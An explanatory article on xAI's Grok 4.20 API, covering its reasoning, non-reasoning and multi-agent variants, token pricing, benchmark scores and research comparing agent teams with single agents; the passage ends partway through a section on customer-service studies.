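# The Grok 4.20 API: reasoning, non-reasoning and multi-agent variants

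## What xAI released in March 2026

Grok 4.20 is a large language model made by the American company xAI. It takes in text and images and replies in text. In March 2026, xAI made the model available to software developers in three variants. The reasoning variant works through a problem before answering, the non-reasoning variant answers immediately, and the multi-agent variant runs several instances of the model, called agents, in parallel on a single request and returns one answer. All three had the same list price and the same request size limit of two million tokens, or roughly a million and a half English words.

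### The company and its changes of name

Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and the company released its first Grok chatbot that November. The name is a verb that the novelist Robert Heinlein coined for deep, intuitive understanding. Most people use Grok in its own app or on the social network X, which has had the same owner as xAI since 2025.

xAI itself changed hands five weeks before it released Grok 4.20 to developers. As Fortune (2026) reported, Musk's rocket company SpaceX announced on 2 February 2026 that it had bought xAI. The old name survived until the summer. Engadget's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026) reproduces the company's own announcement, a post on X of 6 July 2026 with the words "We are now @SpaceXAI". That name lasted three months. In October Musk said that SpaceXAI would become SpaceXSI, as Chu reported in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump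 directive* (2026), after President Donald Trump had called for a shift to the term "Super Intelligence".

The company's developer pages now use its newest name, even in older entries. In SpaceXSI's *Release Notes* (2026), a running log of changes to its services, an entry from November 2024 is headed "LangChain & SpaceXSI", although the name did not exist until almost two years later. The product has kept its old name and appears as "the xAI API" in the log's entry for 21 September 2026. The company was still calling itself xAI on the day Grok 4.20 came out.

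### What a developer buys

An API (application programming interface) lets a developer write a program that sends questions to Grok. The developer pays for the amount of text that goes in and comes out, whereas a chatbot subscriber types questions into an app and pays by the month. For instance, an online shop's mail software might forward every complaint to Grok with an instruction to label it "delivery", "refund" or "other", then file the message under the label Grok returns, all without customers seeing the name Grok.

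Getting started takes a few minutes. The sales page of what is now SpaceXSI tells developers to open an account, create a key (a secret string that identifies the account to charge) and send their program's requests to xAI's servers with the name of the model they want to use. Because the model runs only on those servers, xAI can change the price, the limits or the version behind a name while customers' programs are running. It has since lowered both the price and the size limit of Grok 4.20.

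Both the price and the limit are measured in tokens. A token is a unit of text that a model processes, often a short word like "cat" or part of a longer one like "electroencephalogram". A million tokens come to about 750,000 English words, though the ratio varies with the language and the kind of text, such as prose or code. Since December 2024, xAI has had an online tool where developers can paste a passage and see how its models split it into tokens.

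Input tokens are what a developer sends, and output tokens are what the model generates. If a program sends a 10,000-token report and gets back a 500-token summary, the request uses 500 output tokens and slightly more than 10,000 input tokens, because the instruction to summarise also counts as input. Providers usually charge more per token for output.

The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can process in one request, including its output. Suppose a model has a window of 256,000 tokens and a lawyer's program sends it a bundle of contracts that fills 250,000. That leaves 6,000 for the question and answer together. A bundle too large for the window has to be split across several requests, and the model answers each one using only the contracts in it, unless the developer passes results between requests.

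Reasoning here means generating working notes before giving an answer. A language model produces its output one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. If a user asks when a train arrives that leaves at 14:40 and takes 95 minutes, a model without reasoning has to begin with the answer. A reasoning model first generates notes: 95 minutes is an hour and 35 minutes, an hour after 14:40 is 15:40, and another 35 minutes makes 16:15. It then writes "16:15". The tokens in the notes are called reasoning tokens. xAI charges for them as output, including those the developer never sees, so an answer of a few characters can cost as much as a page of prose.

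Models learn this habit in training. xAI's *Grok 4* (2025), the announcement of an earlier model, describes two stages. In the first, next-token prediction, a model learns to continue ordinary text. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, at first mostly in mathematics and programming, and training reinforces the approaches that led to correct answers. xAI writes that it used reinforcement learning to make its models "think longer about problems" and solve them more accurately.

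### From Grok 4 to Grok 4.20

xAI released Grok 4 to subscribers and through the API on 9 July 2025, with a context window of 256,000 tokens. The model reasoned about every request. The programmer Simon Willison noted in *Grok 4*, the day after the launch, that developers could neither see the reasoning tokens nor turn the reasoning off. This matters little for a hard physics problem, but a shop handling complaints has to pay and wait for reasoning that its questions hardly need.

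Alongside the ordinary model, xAI introduced Grok 4 Heavy, which it sold on a $300-a-month subscription plan. Heavy used more computing power on each question to try several approaches in parallel, so that Grok could, in xAI's words, "consider multiple hypotheses at once". A picture in the announcement shows it at work, with a row of numbered agents that each have a progress bar. The multi-agent variant of Grok 4.20 clearly builds on this idea.

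The other two variants descend from a cheaper line of models. In September 2025 xAI released Grok 4 Fast, which developers could call with or without reasoning. Its successor, Grok 4.1 Fast, followed on 19 November, again under two model names. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Fast and Agent Tools API* (2025) describes one as using reasoning "for maximal intelligence" and the other as omitting it "for instant responses". Like Grok 4 Fast, both had a context window of two million tokens. They cost $0.20 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens.

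xAI introduced a set of built-in tools alongside Grok 4.1 Fast, and runs them on its own servers while handling a request. They let the model search the web and posts on X, look through a customer's uploaded files and run short programs. A model with such tools can act as an agent, which means it chooses a tool for the task, reads the result and repeats these steps until it has enough for an answer. One request from a developer may set off a dozen searches. xAI was therefore already selling a single agent of this kind in November 2025, four months before it offered developers a team of them.

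xAI released Grok 4.20 to consumers as a public beta on 17 February 2026 and opened the API three weeks later. The full consumer launch followed on 19 March, when xAI announced a four-agent version for everyone who paid for SuperGrok (its own subscription) or Premium+ (X's). According to the announcement, quoted in LatestLY's *Grok 4.20 Launched With Multi-Agent Architecture for Deeper Reasoning* (2026), the agents analyse a question and "debate each other". Reports from that month about "Grok 4.20" can therefore concern either the app or the API, and a person's experience with four agents in the app is poor evidence about the non-reasoning variant in the API.

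### The API release

xAI's release notes put the API release on 10 March 2026, in a single line: "Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.20 Multi-agent are live". Other dates are in circulation. The full version names contain the digits "0309", which look like 9 March, and LangDB's *grok-4.20-multi-agent*, a reseller's catalogue page, has the same day. Design for Online's *xAI*, an entry on a small comparison site, has 12 March for the model's listing at another reseller, OpenRouter. Probably xAI fixed the version on the 9th and opened it to customers on the 10th, and the resellers followed in their own time. The release notes are an imperfect log (they omit Grok 4.3, a later model that appears in Google Cloud's *xAI Grok models*), but xAI is best placed to know when it switched on its own service, and 10 March is the better date.

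That one line mentions two products where developers got three variants. The difference is a matter of counting. The reasoning and non-reasoning variants are one model in two settings, and in OpenRouter's *xAI* (2026), a listing from 31 March, they share one entry with a switch for reasoning. xAI gives each setting a name of its own:

| Variant | Exact name | What happens to a request |
|---|---|---|
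| Reasoning | `grok-4.20-0309-reasoning` | The model generates reasoning tokens, then answers |
| Non-reasoning | `grok-4.20-0309-non-reasoning` | The model answers at once |
| Multi-agent | `grok-4.20-multi-agent-0309` | 4 or 16 agents work on it and one of them writes the answer |

The third name puts its parts in a different order, and a request that uses the wrong order will specify a model that does not exist. The names also differed at launch. Aigazine, a news site that covered the release, listed all three with the word "beta", and some resellers ordered the parts differently.

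Many developers reach Grok through resellers. Vercel, which runs a gateway to models from many companies, announced all three variants and recommended the reasoning variant for complex problems and the non-reasoning variant for speed. Google Cloud suggests using the non-reasoning variant for customer support and categorisation, which is exactly the shop's case. Both companies earn money on each request, and their short descriptions indicate what xAI intended but aren't backed by measurements.

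The multi-agent variant is for research questions with many parts. SpaceXSI's documentation page *Multi Agent* describes agents that divide the work, with some searching the web while others analyse data. A leader agent draws on the work of these sub-agents and writes the one answer that the developer receives. The developer chooses between 4 and 16 agents and pays for every agent's tokens. xAI still labels the feature a beta and warns that its behaviour may change. The release notes list no earlier multi-agent model, so this seems to have been the first that xAI sold by the token rather than by the month.

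The training data for all Grok 4.20 variants ends in early September 2025 (OpenRouter lists September 1 and LangDB lists September 10). A developer asking in March 2026 about events of the previous winter would have had to supply the facts in the request or turn on web search.

The Decoder's news report on the release, *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin*, gives the price as "2 or 6 dollars per million tokens". On every request, whichever variant the developer chose, xAI charged $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. The summary of the 10,000-token report would have cost 2 cents for input and 0.3 cents for output. If the model had also generated 2,000 reasoning tokens, they would have added 1.2 cents, four times the cost of generating the summary itself.

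Developers had already been able to choose between reasoning and non-reasoning variants since Grok 4 Fast in September 2025, with a window of two million tokens and at much lower prices than Grok 4.20's. They did not have that choice in xAI's most capable model, Grok 4, which always reasoned and had about an eighth of the window. Grok 4.20 improved on Grok 4 in both respects and, as The Decoder pointed out, was cheaper. Customers of Grok 4.1 Fast had to decide whether better answers, or a team of agents, justified paying ten times as much for input tokens and twelve times as much for output tokens.

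xAI still documents Grok 4.20 in December 2026, but the terms have changed. By June, xAI's *Grok 4.20 (Non-Reasoning)* had a context window of one million tokens and prices of $1.25 and $2.50. Newer models have replaced Grok 4.20 as the flagship, most recently Grok 4.7, which xAI released on 21 September.

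## The reasoning and non-reasoning variants

Given the same request, the reasoning variant begins by generating notes, while the non-reasoning variant starts directly on its answer. A developer can tell the non-reasoning variant to write out its working in the reply, which helps in much the same way as the notes and costs the same per token. However, a program that needs only a figure then has to extract it from the text.

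The developer cannot read the reasoning variant's notes. xAI encrypts them and offers readable summaries only for its newest model, Grok 4.7, according to its developer guide, *Reasoning*. The developer's program receives the answer and a count of the reasoning tokens. For some models, it can also request the encrypted notes and send them back with the next question so the model can continue from its earlier reasoning.

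Google Cloud's *Reasoning for Grok Models* includes a sample response to the question "Who are you?" from the older Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning on. The model generated 124 reasoning tokens before its 50-token answer. At Grok 4.20's launch price, all 174 tokens would have cost about 0.1 cents, against 0.03 cents for the answer alone. The difference is small, but it will recur with every trivial message in a queue. The response also reports the two token counts in separate fields, so a developer who budgets from `completion_tokens`, which counts only the answer, would miss 71% of the output.

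Google Cloud's *Grok 4.20* lists the variants under separate names, as xAI does, with release dates a week apart in April. Switching a working program to a reasoning model may require more than changing the name, because reasoning models reject three optional settings with an error: two that discourage repetition, and `stop`, which ends an answer at a chosen piece of text. Reasoning models can also take far longer to reply, and xAI's sample code for them waits up to an hour before giving up.

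Grok 4.20 has no setting between the reasoning and non-reasoning variants. Its successor, Grok 4.3, lets developers choose how much the model reasons, from "none" to "high". From Grok 4.5 onwards, developers can still choose the amount but can't turn reasoning off, so xAI's flagship models since July 2026 have had no equivalent of the non-reasoning variant.

### Do they share weights?

The difference between the two variants' scores comes from the reasoning if both run on the same weights, the numbers learned in training that determine a model's output. If xAI trained the variants separately, some of the difference may come from the training.

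When xAI launched Grok 4 Fast, it wrote that "the same model weights" handled both reasoning and non-reasoning requests, with the kind of response set by a system prompt (instructions placed ahead of the conversation). It has published no such statement about Grok 4.20. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), a report on the model's training and safety tests, distinguishes a single-agent mode from a multi-agent mode and never mentions a non-reasoning one. Microsoft, which also resells the model, lists its architecture in *Grok 4.2 Reasoning* (2026) as "The provider has not supplied this information."

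Still, the two variants probably share weights. xAI had already merged the two modes in the model line these variants come from, and both variants generate tokens at about the same speed, as one would expect of a single model. xAI's page for the non-reasoning variant also repeats the text of *Grok 4.20*, its page for the reasoning variant, and even lists reasoning as a capability. But two separately trained models of the same size would also run at the same speed, and the repeated text may just be careless copying.

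### The scores at launch

Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs the same tests on models from many companies, tested both variants at launch. Its main score, the Intelligence Index, was then an average of ten tests. The table shows the Index and scores on six of the ten tests, as reproduced in Design for Online's *Grok 4.20 0309 (Reasoning)* (2026) and *Grok 4.20 0309 (Non-reasoning)* (2026).

| Test | What the model has to do | Reasoning | Non-reasoning |
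|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | Average of ten tests | 48.5 | 29.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer multiple-choice science questions at graduate level | 88.5% | 78.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer expert questions on which leading models do badly | 30% | 22.5% |
| SciCode | Write code for scientific problems | 44.7% | 32.2% |
| τ²-Bench Telecom | Solve a simulated phone customer's problem | 96.5% | 69.6% |
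| IFBench | Obey exact instructions about the form of an answer | 82.9% | 47.8% |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | Finish a job on a computer by typing commands | 40.9% | 22% |

The two Index scores agree with other reports from that month. The Decoder reported Artificial Analysis's result as 48 with reasoning, and Build Fast with AI, a company blog, reported 30 without it.

The gap between the variants depends heavily on the task. On GPQA Diamond, the non-reasoning variant gets about twice as many questions wrong as the reasoning variant. On IFBench it fails three times as often, and on τ²-Bench Telecom almost nine times as often. GPQA Diamond's four-option science questions partly test recall, and reasoning does little to supply a fact the model never learned. IFBench instructions may specify how often a word appears or how each sentence ends, so it helps to draft the answer and check it before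 giving it.

In the telecom test, mistakes accumulate, so a difference that is barely visible in a single reply can become large over a whole conversation. If a case took twelve steps and a single mistake ruined it, a model that got each step right 97% of the time would finish 69% of its cases, and one that got each step right 99.7% of the time would finish 96.5%. The twelve steps are invented, but the results match the two scores in the table.

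Google Cloud recommends the non-reasoning variant for both customer support and categorisation. Categorising a complaint takes one step, but support like that in the telecom test takes many, because the model has to look up an account, change settings and talk the customer through a repair. Without reasoning, Grok 4.20 failed three in ten of the telecom cases.

The test conditions differed slightly. Under its current *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis limits non-reasoning models to 16,384 tokens per answer and allows reasoning models the maximum set by their makers. It also sets the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each token, to 0 for non-reasoning models and usually to 0.6 for reasoning models. These are ordinary settings and probably account for little of a 35-point gap on IFBench.

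The reasoning variant was good but not among the best. It scored six points more on the Index than Grok 4, which had 42 and was eight months older, but nine fewer than that week's leaders, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which had 57. Turning reasoning off lowered Grok 4.20's score by twice that nine-point gap. It still beat most non-reasoning models, whose median in its price range was 21 according to Build Fast with AI.

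Without reasoning, Grok 4.20 also scored below xAI's cheaper model, Grok 4.1 Fast. gu-log's *Grok 4.20 Is Here* (2026), a blog post retelling Artificial Analysis's launch results, places Grok 4.1 Fast nine points behind the reasoning variant. That puts it at 39, presumably with its own reasoning on, which is nine points above the non-reasoning variant at a fraction of the price. In March 2026, a developer whose program could wait a few seconds had little reason to pay for the non-reasoning variant.

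### A strong agent on one test and a weak one on another

According to Aigazine, the reasoning variant scored 96.5% on τ²-Bench Telecom, the second-best result in the field and 1.7 points behind the first. It scored 1,062 on GDPval-AA, also a test of agents, which gu-log describes as clearly behind the leading models and roughly level with Grok 4.1 Fast.

In the telecom test, the model plays a support agent with a rulebook and a fixed set of tools. A second language model plays a customer with a phone fault, which might be a loss of mobile data. The customer can check or change things on the phone when asked. At the end, a program checks whether the fault is gone. The goal is definite and the rulebook covers the procedure, so the model succeeds by following it without error. Grok 4.20 is good at following instructions, as IFBench also shows.

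GDPval-AA consists of 220 tasks taken from paid work, and the model has to deliver finished files. For example, it might get a folder of sales records and have to return a workbook and a memo for a manager. There are no set rules for what the memo should contain, and a program can't check whether it is any good, so judges compare two models' work on the same task and pick the better one. Artificial Analysis turns these choices into an Elo rating, the system used in chess. A model can follow every instruction and still lose to one that found an error in the records or laid out the workbook more clearly.

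Only the difference between two Elo ratings is meaningful. A model *d* points behind another is expected to win 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)) of their comparisons, which is 36% for a 100-point gap and 9% for a 400-point gap.

For a developer with work of the second kind, the GDPval-AA score is the better guide. The telecom test had also become too easy to tell good models apart, since several scored within a few points of 100%, though it still shows a difference between Grok 4.20 with reasoning and without it.

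### Speed

According to gu-log, Artificial Analysis measured Grok 4.20 at 267 tokens (about 200 words) a second at launch. Build Fast with AI gives 232 tokens a second for the non-reasoning variant. So the variant that xAI and its resellers recommend for speed finishes sooner because it generates fewer tokens, not because it generates them faster.

The reasoning variant takes longer to begin its answer. For the April 2026 version, Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.20 0309 v2* lists 7.41 seconds to the first answer token with reasoning and 1.13 without. The reasoning variant is still fairly quick for its kind, as the median for similarly priced models is 12.59 seconds. A 500-token answer would take about 11 seconds in total with reasoning and 5 without.

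These figures vary because they depend on xAI's servers and their load as well as on the model. An earlier reading by Artificial Analysis was 9.23 and 1.21 seconds, and its *Grok 4.20 0309 v2 (Reasoning)* reports almost 20 seconds for the reasoning variant. Output speeds in the three readings range from 118 to 144 tokens a second, about half of what Artificial Analysis measured in March. A developer who needs a reply within a fixed time should measure it repeatedly from their own program.

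Multiplying the delay by the generation speed also gives a rough estimate of how many tokens the model uses to reason. In the first reading, reasoning added 6.3 seconds at 144 tokens a second, or about 900 tokens. The earlier reading gives nearly 1,100. The reasoning variant therefore generates about a thousand tokens before it starts to answer on the firm's standard speed test.

### When reasoning is worth paying for

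A thousand reasoning tokens cost 0.6 cents at the launch price and 0.25 cents at today's. The break-even point is the extra cost of a request divided by the gain in the success rate. If a mistake costs more than that, reasoning saves the developer money.

For work that resembles IFBench, such as product descriptions that must follow a strict template, reasoning raises the success rate by 35 percentage points and costs an extra 0.6 cents, so it breaks even if an error costs 1.7 cents. Almost any error costs more than that, if only because someone has to notice it. For a support conversation of ten replies, each with a thousand reasoning tokens, the extra cost is 6 cents and the gain on the telecom test is 27 points. The break-even point is therefore about 22 cents, far less than it costs a phone company when a customer has to call again.

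For sorting complaints, by contrast, reasoning may not be worth the extra money. Suppose the non-reasoning variant labels 98% of them correctly and the reasoning variant 99%. A shop with 10,000 complaints a day would pay $60 more a day to avoid 100 errors, or 60 cents per error. At today's price it would be 25 cents. If a clerk can refile a message in a few seconds, the non-reasoning variant is the better choice.

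The 1,000-token figure is an average for one kind of prompt, and hard problems take more. A science question that needed 10,000 reasoning tokens would cost an extra 6 cents at the launch price. With the 10-point gain on GPQA Diamond, reasoning would break even if a wrong answer cost 60 cents, which is trivial for a drug company but a lot for a free homework app. The percentages come from benchmarks, and developers can replace them with their own by running a few hundred real requests through both variants and counting the errors.

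Latency can decide the choice between the variants, regardless of price. The reasoning variant takes about seven seconds to begin answering, which is too long for a phone call. An agent that makes twenty calls in a row would wait a total of two and a half minutes for answers to begin with the reasoning variant, and 23 seconds with the non-reasoning one. The delay doesn't matter for jobs that run overnight.

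If a program can check answers automatically, for example by testing whether a form is complete, it can send each request to the non-reasoning variant first and resend only the failures to the reasoning variant. If a third of the answers fail the check, the developer pays for reasoning on a third of the requests, plus the failed first attempts. This does not help with errors the program can't detect, such as a wrong but plausible figure.

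### The April version and the later scores

Artificial Analysis lists a second version of the model, "0309 v2", which it dates to 7 April 2026. xAI published its system card on the same day, but its release notes have no entry for a new version that month, and "v2" does not appear in its model names. xAI dropped "beta" from the names around this time, so v2 may be the version that came out of beta, but xAI has not explained what changed.

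The results for v2 with reasoning were mixed. LLMBase, another catalogue that copies from Artificial Analysis, lists the scores in *Grok 4.20 0309 v2 (Reasoning)*. The Index rose slightly, to 49.3, and GPQA Diamond rose from 88.5% to 91.1%, but Terminal-Bench Hard fell from 40.9% to 37.9% and τ²-Bench Telecom from 96.5% to 93%. The telecom test has only 114 cases, so that drop amounts to four of them and may well be chance. Three of the copied figures (the Index, the telecom score and the IFBench score of 81%) match those in Artificial Analysis' *xAI has launched Grok 4.3* (2026), which compares the next model with v2.

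The clearest gain was on GDPval-AA, where v2 scored 1,179, which was 117 points higher than the March version. By the Elo formula, v2 should beat the March version in about two out of three comparisons. Three weeks later, at the end of April, Grok 4.3 reached 1,500, a much larger gain.

Without reasoning, v2 was if anything worse. LLMBase's *Grok 4.20 0309 v2 (Non-reasoning)* lists an Index of 29, a Terminal-Bench Hard score of 16.7%, down from 22%, and a telecom score of 59.9%, down from 69.6%. The telecom drop is about eleven cases and is harder to put down to chance. A developer who used the non-reasoning variant as a support agent in March had reason to test it again in April.

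Grok 4.20's Index scores are now much lower because the Index has changed. Artificial Analysis estimates v2 at 26 with reasoning, and the comparison site CloudPrice shows 21.8 for the variant without reasoning. The individual test results CloudPrice lists beside that score are the same as before, to the single digit it prints. Artificial Analysis replaces tests that leading models have mastered with harder ones, which lowers every model's score. Grok 4.3 scored 53 in April but must have stood at 38 by August, when Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the new Grok 4.6 a score of 61 and put it 23 points ahead of Grok 4.3.

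The current Index, version 5.0.1, has nine tests and includes none of the six in the table above in the form that Grok 4.20 took in March. The score of 26 is therefore comparable with the median of 28 that Artificial Analysis gives for similar models on the same page, but not with the 48 from the launch. GDPval-AA is no longer part of the Index, and Artificial Analysis has also revised the test's scale, so Grok 4.6's August rating of 1,753 is not comparable with v2's 1,179.

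## The multi-agent variant

In the multi-agent variant, 4 or 16 agents each reason about the same request and discuss what they find, whereas the reasoning variant generates a single sequence of notes.

### One request, step by step

SpaceXSI's guide to the variant, last updated on 24 November 2026, includes a sample request from someone building a payments app who wants to know the rules for digital payments in Singapore, Indonesia and the Philippines.

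The developer's program sends this question to xAI with the model name `grok-4.20-multi-agent` and a list of the built-in tools the agents may use. xAI's servers start the agents, and each reasons about the question and can call tools independently. One agent might search for Singapore's licensing rules while another reads about Indonesia's. The servers run each search and return the results to the agents, which discuss their findings. The leader agent then uses the discussion to write the answer. If the developer allows no tools, the agents still discuss the question but can use only what the model learned in training.

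xAI has published little beyond this outline. It has not explained who divides up the question, how many rounds of discussion there are, or what the leader does when two agents disagree. The token counts give some clues. Cloudflare's *Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent*, a page from an internet company that resells the model, reproduces complete responses from 1 and 2 May 2026, all with four agents.

| Request | Input tokens | Reasoning tokens | Answer tokens |
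|---|---|---|---|
| Why the moon looks larger near the horizon | 3,682 | 2,230 | 89 |
| When two approaching trains meet | 12,473 | 2,384 | 176 |
| The three laws of thermodynamics | 11,014 | 2,704 | 455 |
| One dish for each of three days in Tokyo | 16,886 | 6,288 | 155 |
| The week's news about xAI, with web search | 98,165 | 7,740 | 347 |

The thermodynamics question is about ten tokens long, but xAI counted 11,014 input tokens. xAI's system must have added the rest, presumably as instructions to each agent and messages between agents, which count as input for every agent that reads them. About three quarters of the input was cached, as one would expect if several agents read the same text.

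The reasoning is also long for such easy questions. The three sentences about food in Tokyo took 6,288 reasoning tokens, forty times the length of the answer. The reasoning variant uses about a thousand on Artificial Analysis's speed test, which has a different prompt.

### An effort setting that counts agents

The multi-agent variant accepts the same `reasoning.effort` setting as Grok 4.3, but uses it to choose the number of agents instead of the amount of reasoning. Setting it to "low" or "medium" gives 4 agents, and "high" or "xhigh" gives 16. xAI's SDK has a clearer name for the setting, `agent_count`, which can be 4 or 16. Cloudflare's sample requests that left out `reasoning.effort` ran at "medium", so the default seems to be 4 agents.

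If a program written for Grok 4.3 sets effort to high and a developer switches it to the multi-agent model by changing only the model name, every request will start 16 agents, which the developer may not expect. There is also no documented way to keep four agents and have each think longer.

SpaceXSI recommends 4 agents for focused questions and 16 for complex ones. Its example of a focused question is how the internet protocols TCP and UDP differ, and its example of a complex one is a comparison of three programming languages on four criteria.

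*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measures how many tokens teams of agents use to build web applications. Tokens per agent fell until a team had about 8 agents and then rose. If that pattern holds, going from 8 agents to 16 would more than double total token use. Writing software is different from research, and the result concerns token use, not the quality of the work. Still, it is a reason to start with 4 agents and move to 16 only if the answers improve.

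### What comes back and what stays hidden

The developer receives the leader's answer and tool calls. The response leaves out the sub-agents' reasoning, tool calls and outputs unless the developer sets `use_encrypted_content`, which includes them in encrypted form. The developer can't read them, but can send them back with a follow-up question so that the agents continue from their earlier findings. The developer can also continue a conversation by giving the identifier of the previous response.

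SpaceXSI says it leaves this material out to keep the response "clean and focused", but that doesn't explain why the material is encrypted even for developers who ask for it. xAI presumably also wants to stop rivals from training their own models on it.

Cloudflare's news request illustrates how much is missing. xAI billed it for 21 web searches, about half of its 20-cent cost. The response shows only five tool calls: four searches and one opened page. At least 16 of the billed searches left no visible trace, not even the search terms. The response's five reasoning entries are all empty. The answer cites four web pages, but the leader visibly opened only one of them, xAI's own news page. Sub-agents may have read the other three in full, or the leader may have relied on excerpts in its search results.

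If an answer like this is wrong, a developer can open the cited pages and check whether they support it, but can't find out where the error came from. A sub-agent may have read an outdated page, the leader may have garbled a correct finding, or the leader may have ignored an agent that spotted the mistake. The remedy depends on the cause. The developer might restrict the search to certain websites in the first case and ask for a simpler answer in the second.

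Omissions are even harder to assess. If the answer on payment rules leaves out an Indonesian licence, the developer cannot tell whether the agents searched for one and found nothing or never searched. The company would need a lawyer to check the whole answer, including the parts with good citations.

### Technical limits

The variant accepts requests only in the Responses format or through xAI's own SDK. A program that uses Chat Completions, OpenAI's older format, has to change how it builds requests and reads replies. Oracle, another reseller, also lists only Responses endpoints on its page *xAI Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent*.

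More seriously, the variant can't use client-side tools. Suppose an online shop's program has a function that looks up an order. The reasoning variant can have the program run it and then continue with the result, but the multi-agent variant can't, so it has no direct access to the shop's records.

The multi-agent variant can use xAI's built-in tools and remote servers that support the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to offer tools to a model over a network. xAI's servers contact an MCP server directly, without going through the developer's program. The shop could therefore offer its order lookup on an MCP server, but it would have to secure a service that accepts outside requests, possibly from 16 agents at once.

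xAI's own pages disagree about this restriction. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent Beta*, the model's catalogue page, listed function calling as a capability in late November, the same week that SpaceXSI updated the guide that rules it out. The two pages already disagreed in the summer. Resellers are split as well: Oracle lists function calling as available, and OpenRouter lists it as unavailable. The guide is probably right. It deals with this variant in detail and gives the exclusion an entry of its own, while the catalogue page has a short standard list of features. A developer can settle the matter with one test request.

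Developers can cap the output with `max_output_tokens`. In June, SpaceXSI listed the older `max_tokens` setting as unsupported, but not `max_output_tokens`, which Cloudflare's requests had used without an error in May. The guide does not specify whether the cap covers the sub-agents' tokens, so relying on it as a spending limit is risky.

xAI also limits each customer to 9 requests a second and 2.5 million tokens a minute. In practice the token limit comes first. Requests as large as the news search would reach it after 23 a minute, and even the thermodynamics question could run only about three times a second.

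The variant was still in beta in late November, more than eight months after its release.

### The four named agents in the app

Many descriptions of "Grok 4.20 multi-agent" are about the consumer app. Skila AI's *Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent AI* (2026), a typical example published five days before the API release, describes four agents with fixed roles. Grok, the captain, assigns the work; Harper does research; Benjamin handles mathematics, code and logic; and Lucas looks for unusual ideas and blind spots.

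xAI has confirmed that the app has four agents and that they debate, but apparently not their names or roles. Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology site, traces the names to independent write-ups and found no xAI paper that confirms them. Verdent, which makes coding software, also attributes them to community sources.

The API guide describes agents that specialise in parts of the research, but it mentions no named agents. Four fixed characters would also be too few for a team of 16. Skila AI also claims that a team in the app costs only 1.5 to 2.5 times as much to run as a single agent because the agents share computation. Even if that is true of xAI's own costs, API customers pay for every agent's tokens.

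The design seems to have changed since Grok 4 Heavy. According to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, a news item on that launch, Heavy's agents each worked on the input independently and then compared findings. SpaceXSI describes Grok 4.20's agents as a team that also divides the work. The difference matters because experiments have found that how a team is organised can determine whether using several agents helps at all.

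### Does a team beat one agent with the same tokens?

If a team of agents uses five times as many tokens as a single agent and gives better answers, the extra tokens may be the whole reason. To find out whether teamwork itself helps, researchers have to give the team and the single agent the same amount of computation.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) made the broadest such comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, testing nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of work, each as a single agent and in four types of team. To keep the computation equal, they gave the single agent more rounds of reasoning than each member of a team. The type of team closest to xAI's design has a lead agent that directs the others and combines their results. The table gives average success rates on four of the tests.

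| Test | One agent | Team with a leader | Best type of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 63% |
| Web research | 32% | 32% | 35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 62% | 66% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 35% |

The financial tasks suited a team because they split easily. One agent could read regulatory filings while others followed different leads. A single agent had to do these one at a time and ran out of rounds before it had looked far enough. The Minecraft tasks were short chains in which each step depended on the one before. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the object. A team divided these steps among three agents, although only the crafting agent had anything useful to do, and used up its budget on messages.

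The web research result is the most relevant one for buyers of the multi-agent variant, and it is modest. The team with a leader did no better than one agent, while agents that talked to each other without a leader gained three points. Agents that worked separately and had their results simply joined together did about a third worse than one agent. The payment-rules question is probably more like the financial tasks, because each country can be researched on its own. In a question such as "who first proposed this, and what did they work on next?", the second part can't be researched until the first is answered.

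Kim and colleagues also proposed, as a rule of thumb, that teams of agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of the tasks, because fewer errors are left to fix but coordination still adds overhead. This threshold is rough because their statistical model explains only a little over a third of the variation in results.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, controlled the number of thinking tokens more directly. They compared a single agent with five types of team on four models, using questions that require linking several facts. With 1,000 thinking tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8% and the best type of team, a debate, averaged 38.8%. With 10,000, they were nearly equal, at 42.6% and 42.3%. Teams were clearly ahead only with 100 tokens, which were too few for either a single agent or a team to reason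 properly.

They also have a theoretical argument for why one agent should do at least as well. Let *C* be everything the single agent has in front of it, *M* the messages that a team produces from *C*, and *Y* the correct answer. Then

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*),

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can lose information about the answer but can't add any. An agent with the full material could always write the summary itself and answer from that, so it never has to do worse than an agent that sees only the summary.

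The argument assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of what it has read, which real models don't do. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the tokens in the source text with random ones, a team of agents that worked in steps overtook the single agent. When they instead added irrelevant sentences on the same topic, the single agent stayed ahead. Ordinary web research is probably closer to the second case, but these tests involved no searching. In xAI's variant the sub-agents fetch new pages, and a single agent would have its theoretical advantage only if it had the time and tokens to read all of them.

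Their error analysis is relevant to Grok's hidden sub-agents. One model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got 124 questions right when working alone but wrong when working as a team. For 23 of those questions, the right answer was in the team's notes but not in its final reply. A developer who could read the notes would spot this. With Grok's multi-agent variant, the developer couldn't distinguish it from a case where no agent had found the answer.

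The worst results for teams come from customer service. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, ran about 7,950 simulated conversations on the airline, retail and telecom parts of τ²-bench, the family of tests that includes the telecom test used to evaluate Grok 4.20. Each team of agents had one to talk to the customer, one to use the database and one to advise on company policy. Yang and Shi capped the team's output tokens at a level based on how many a single agent had used.

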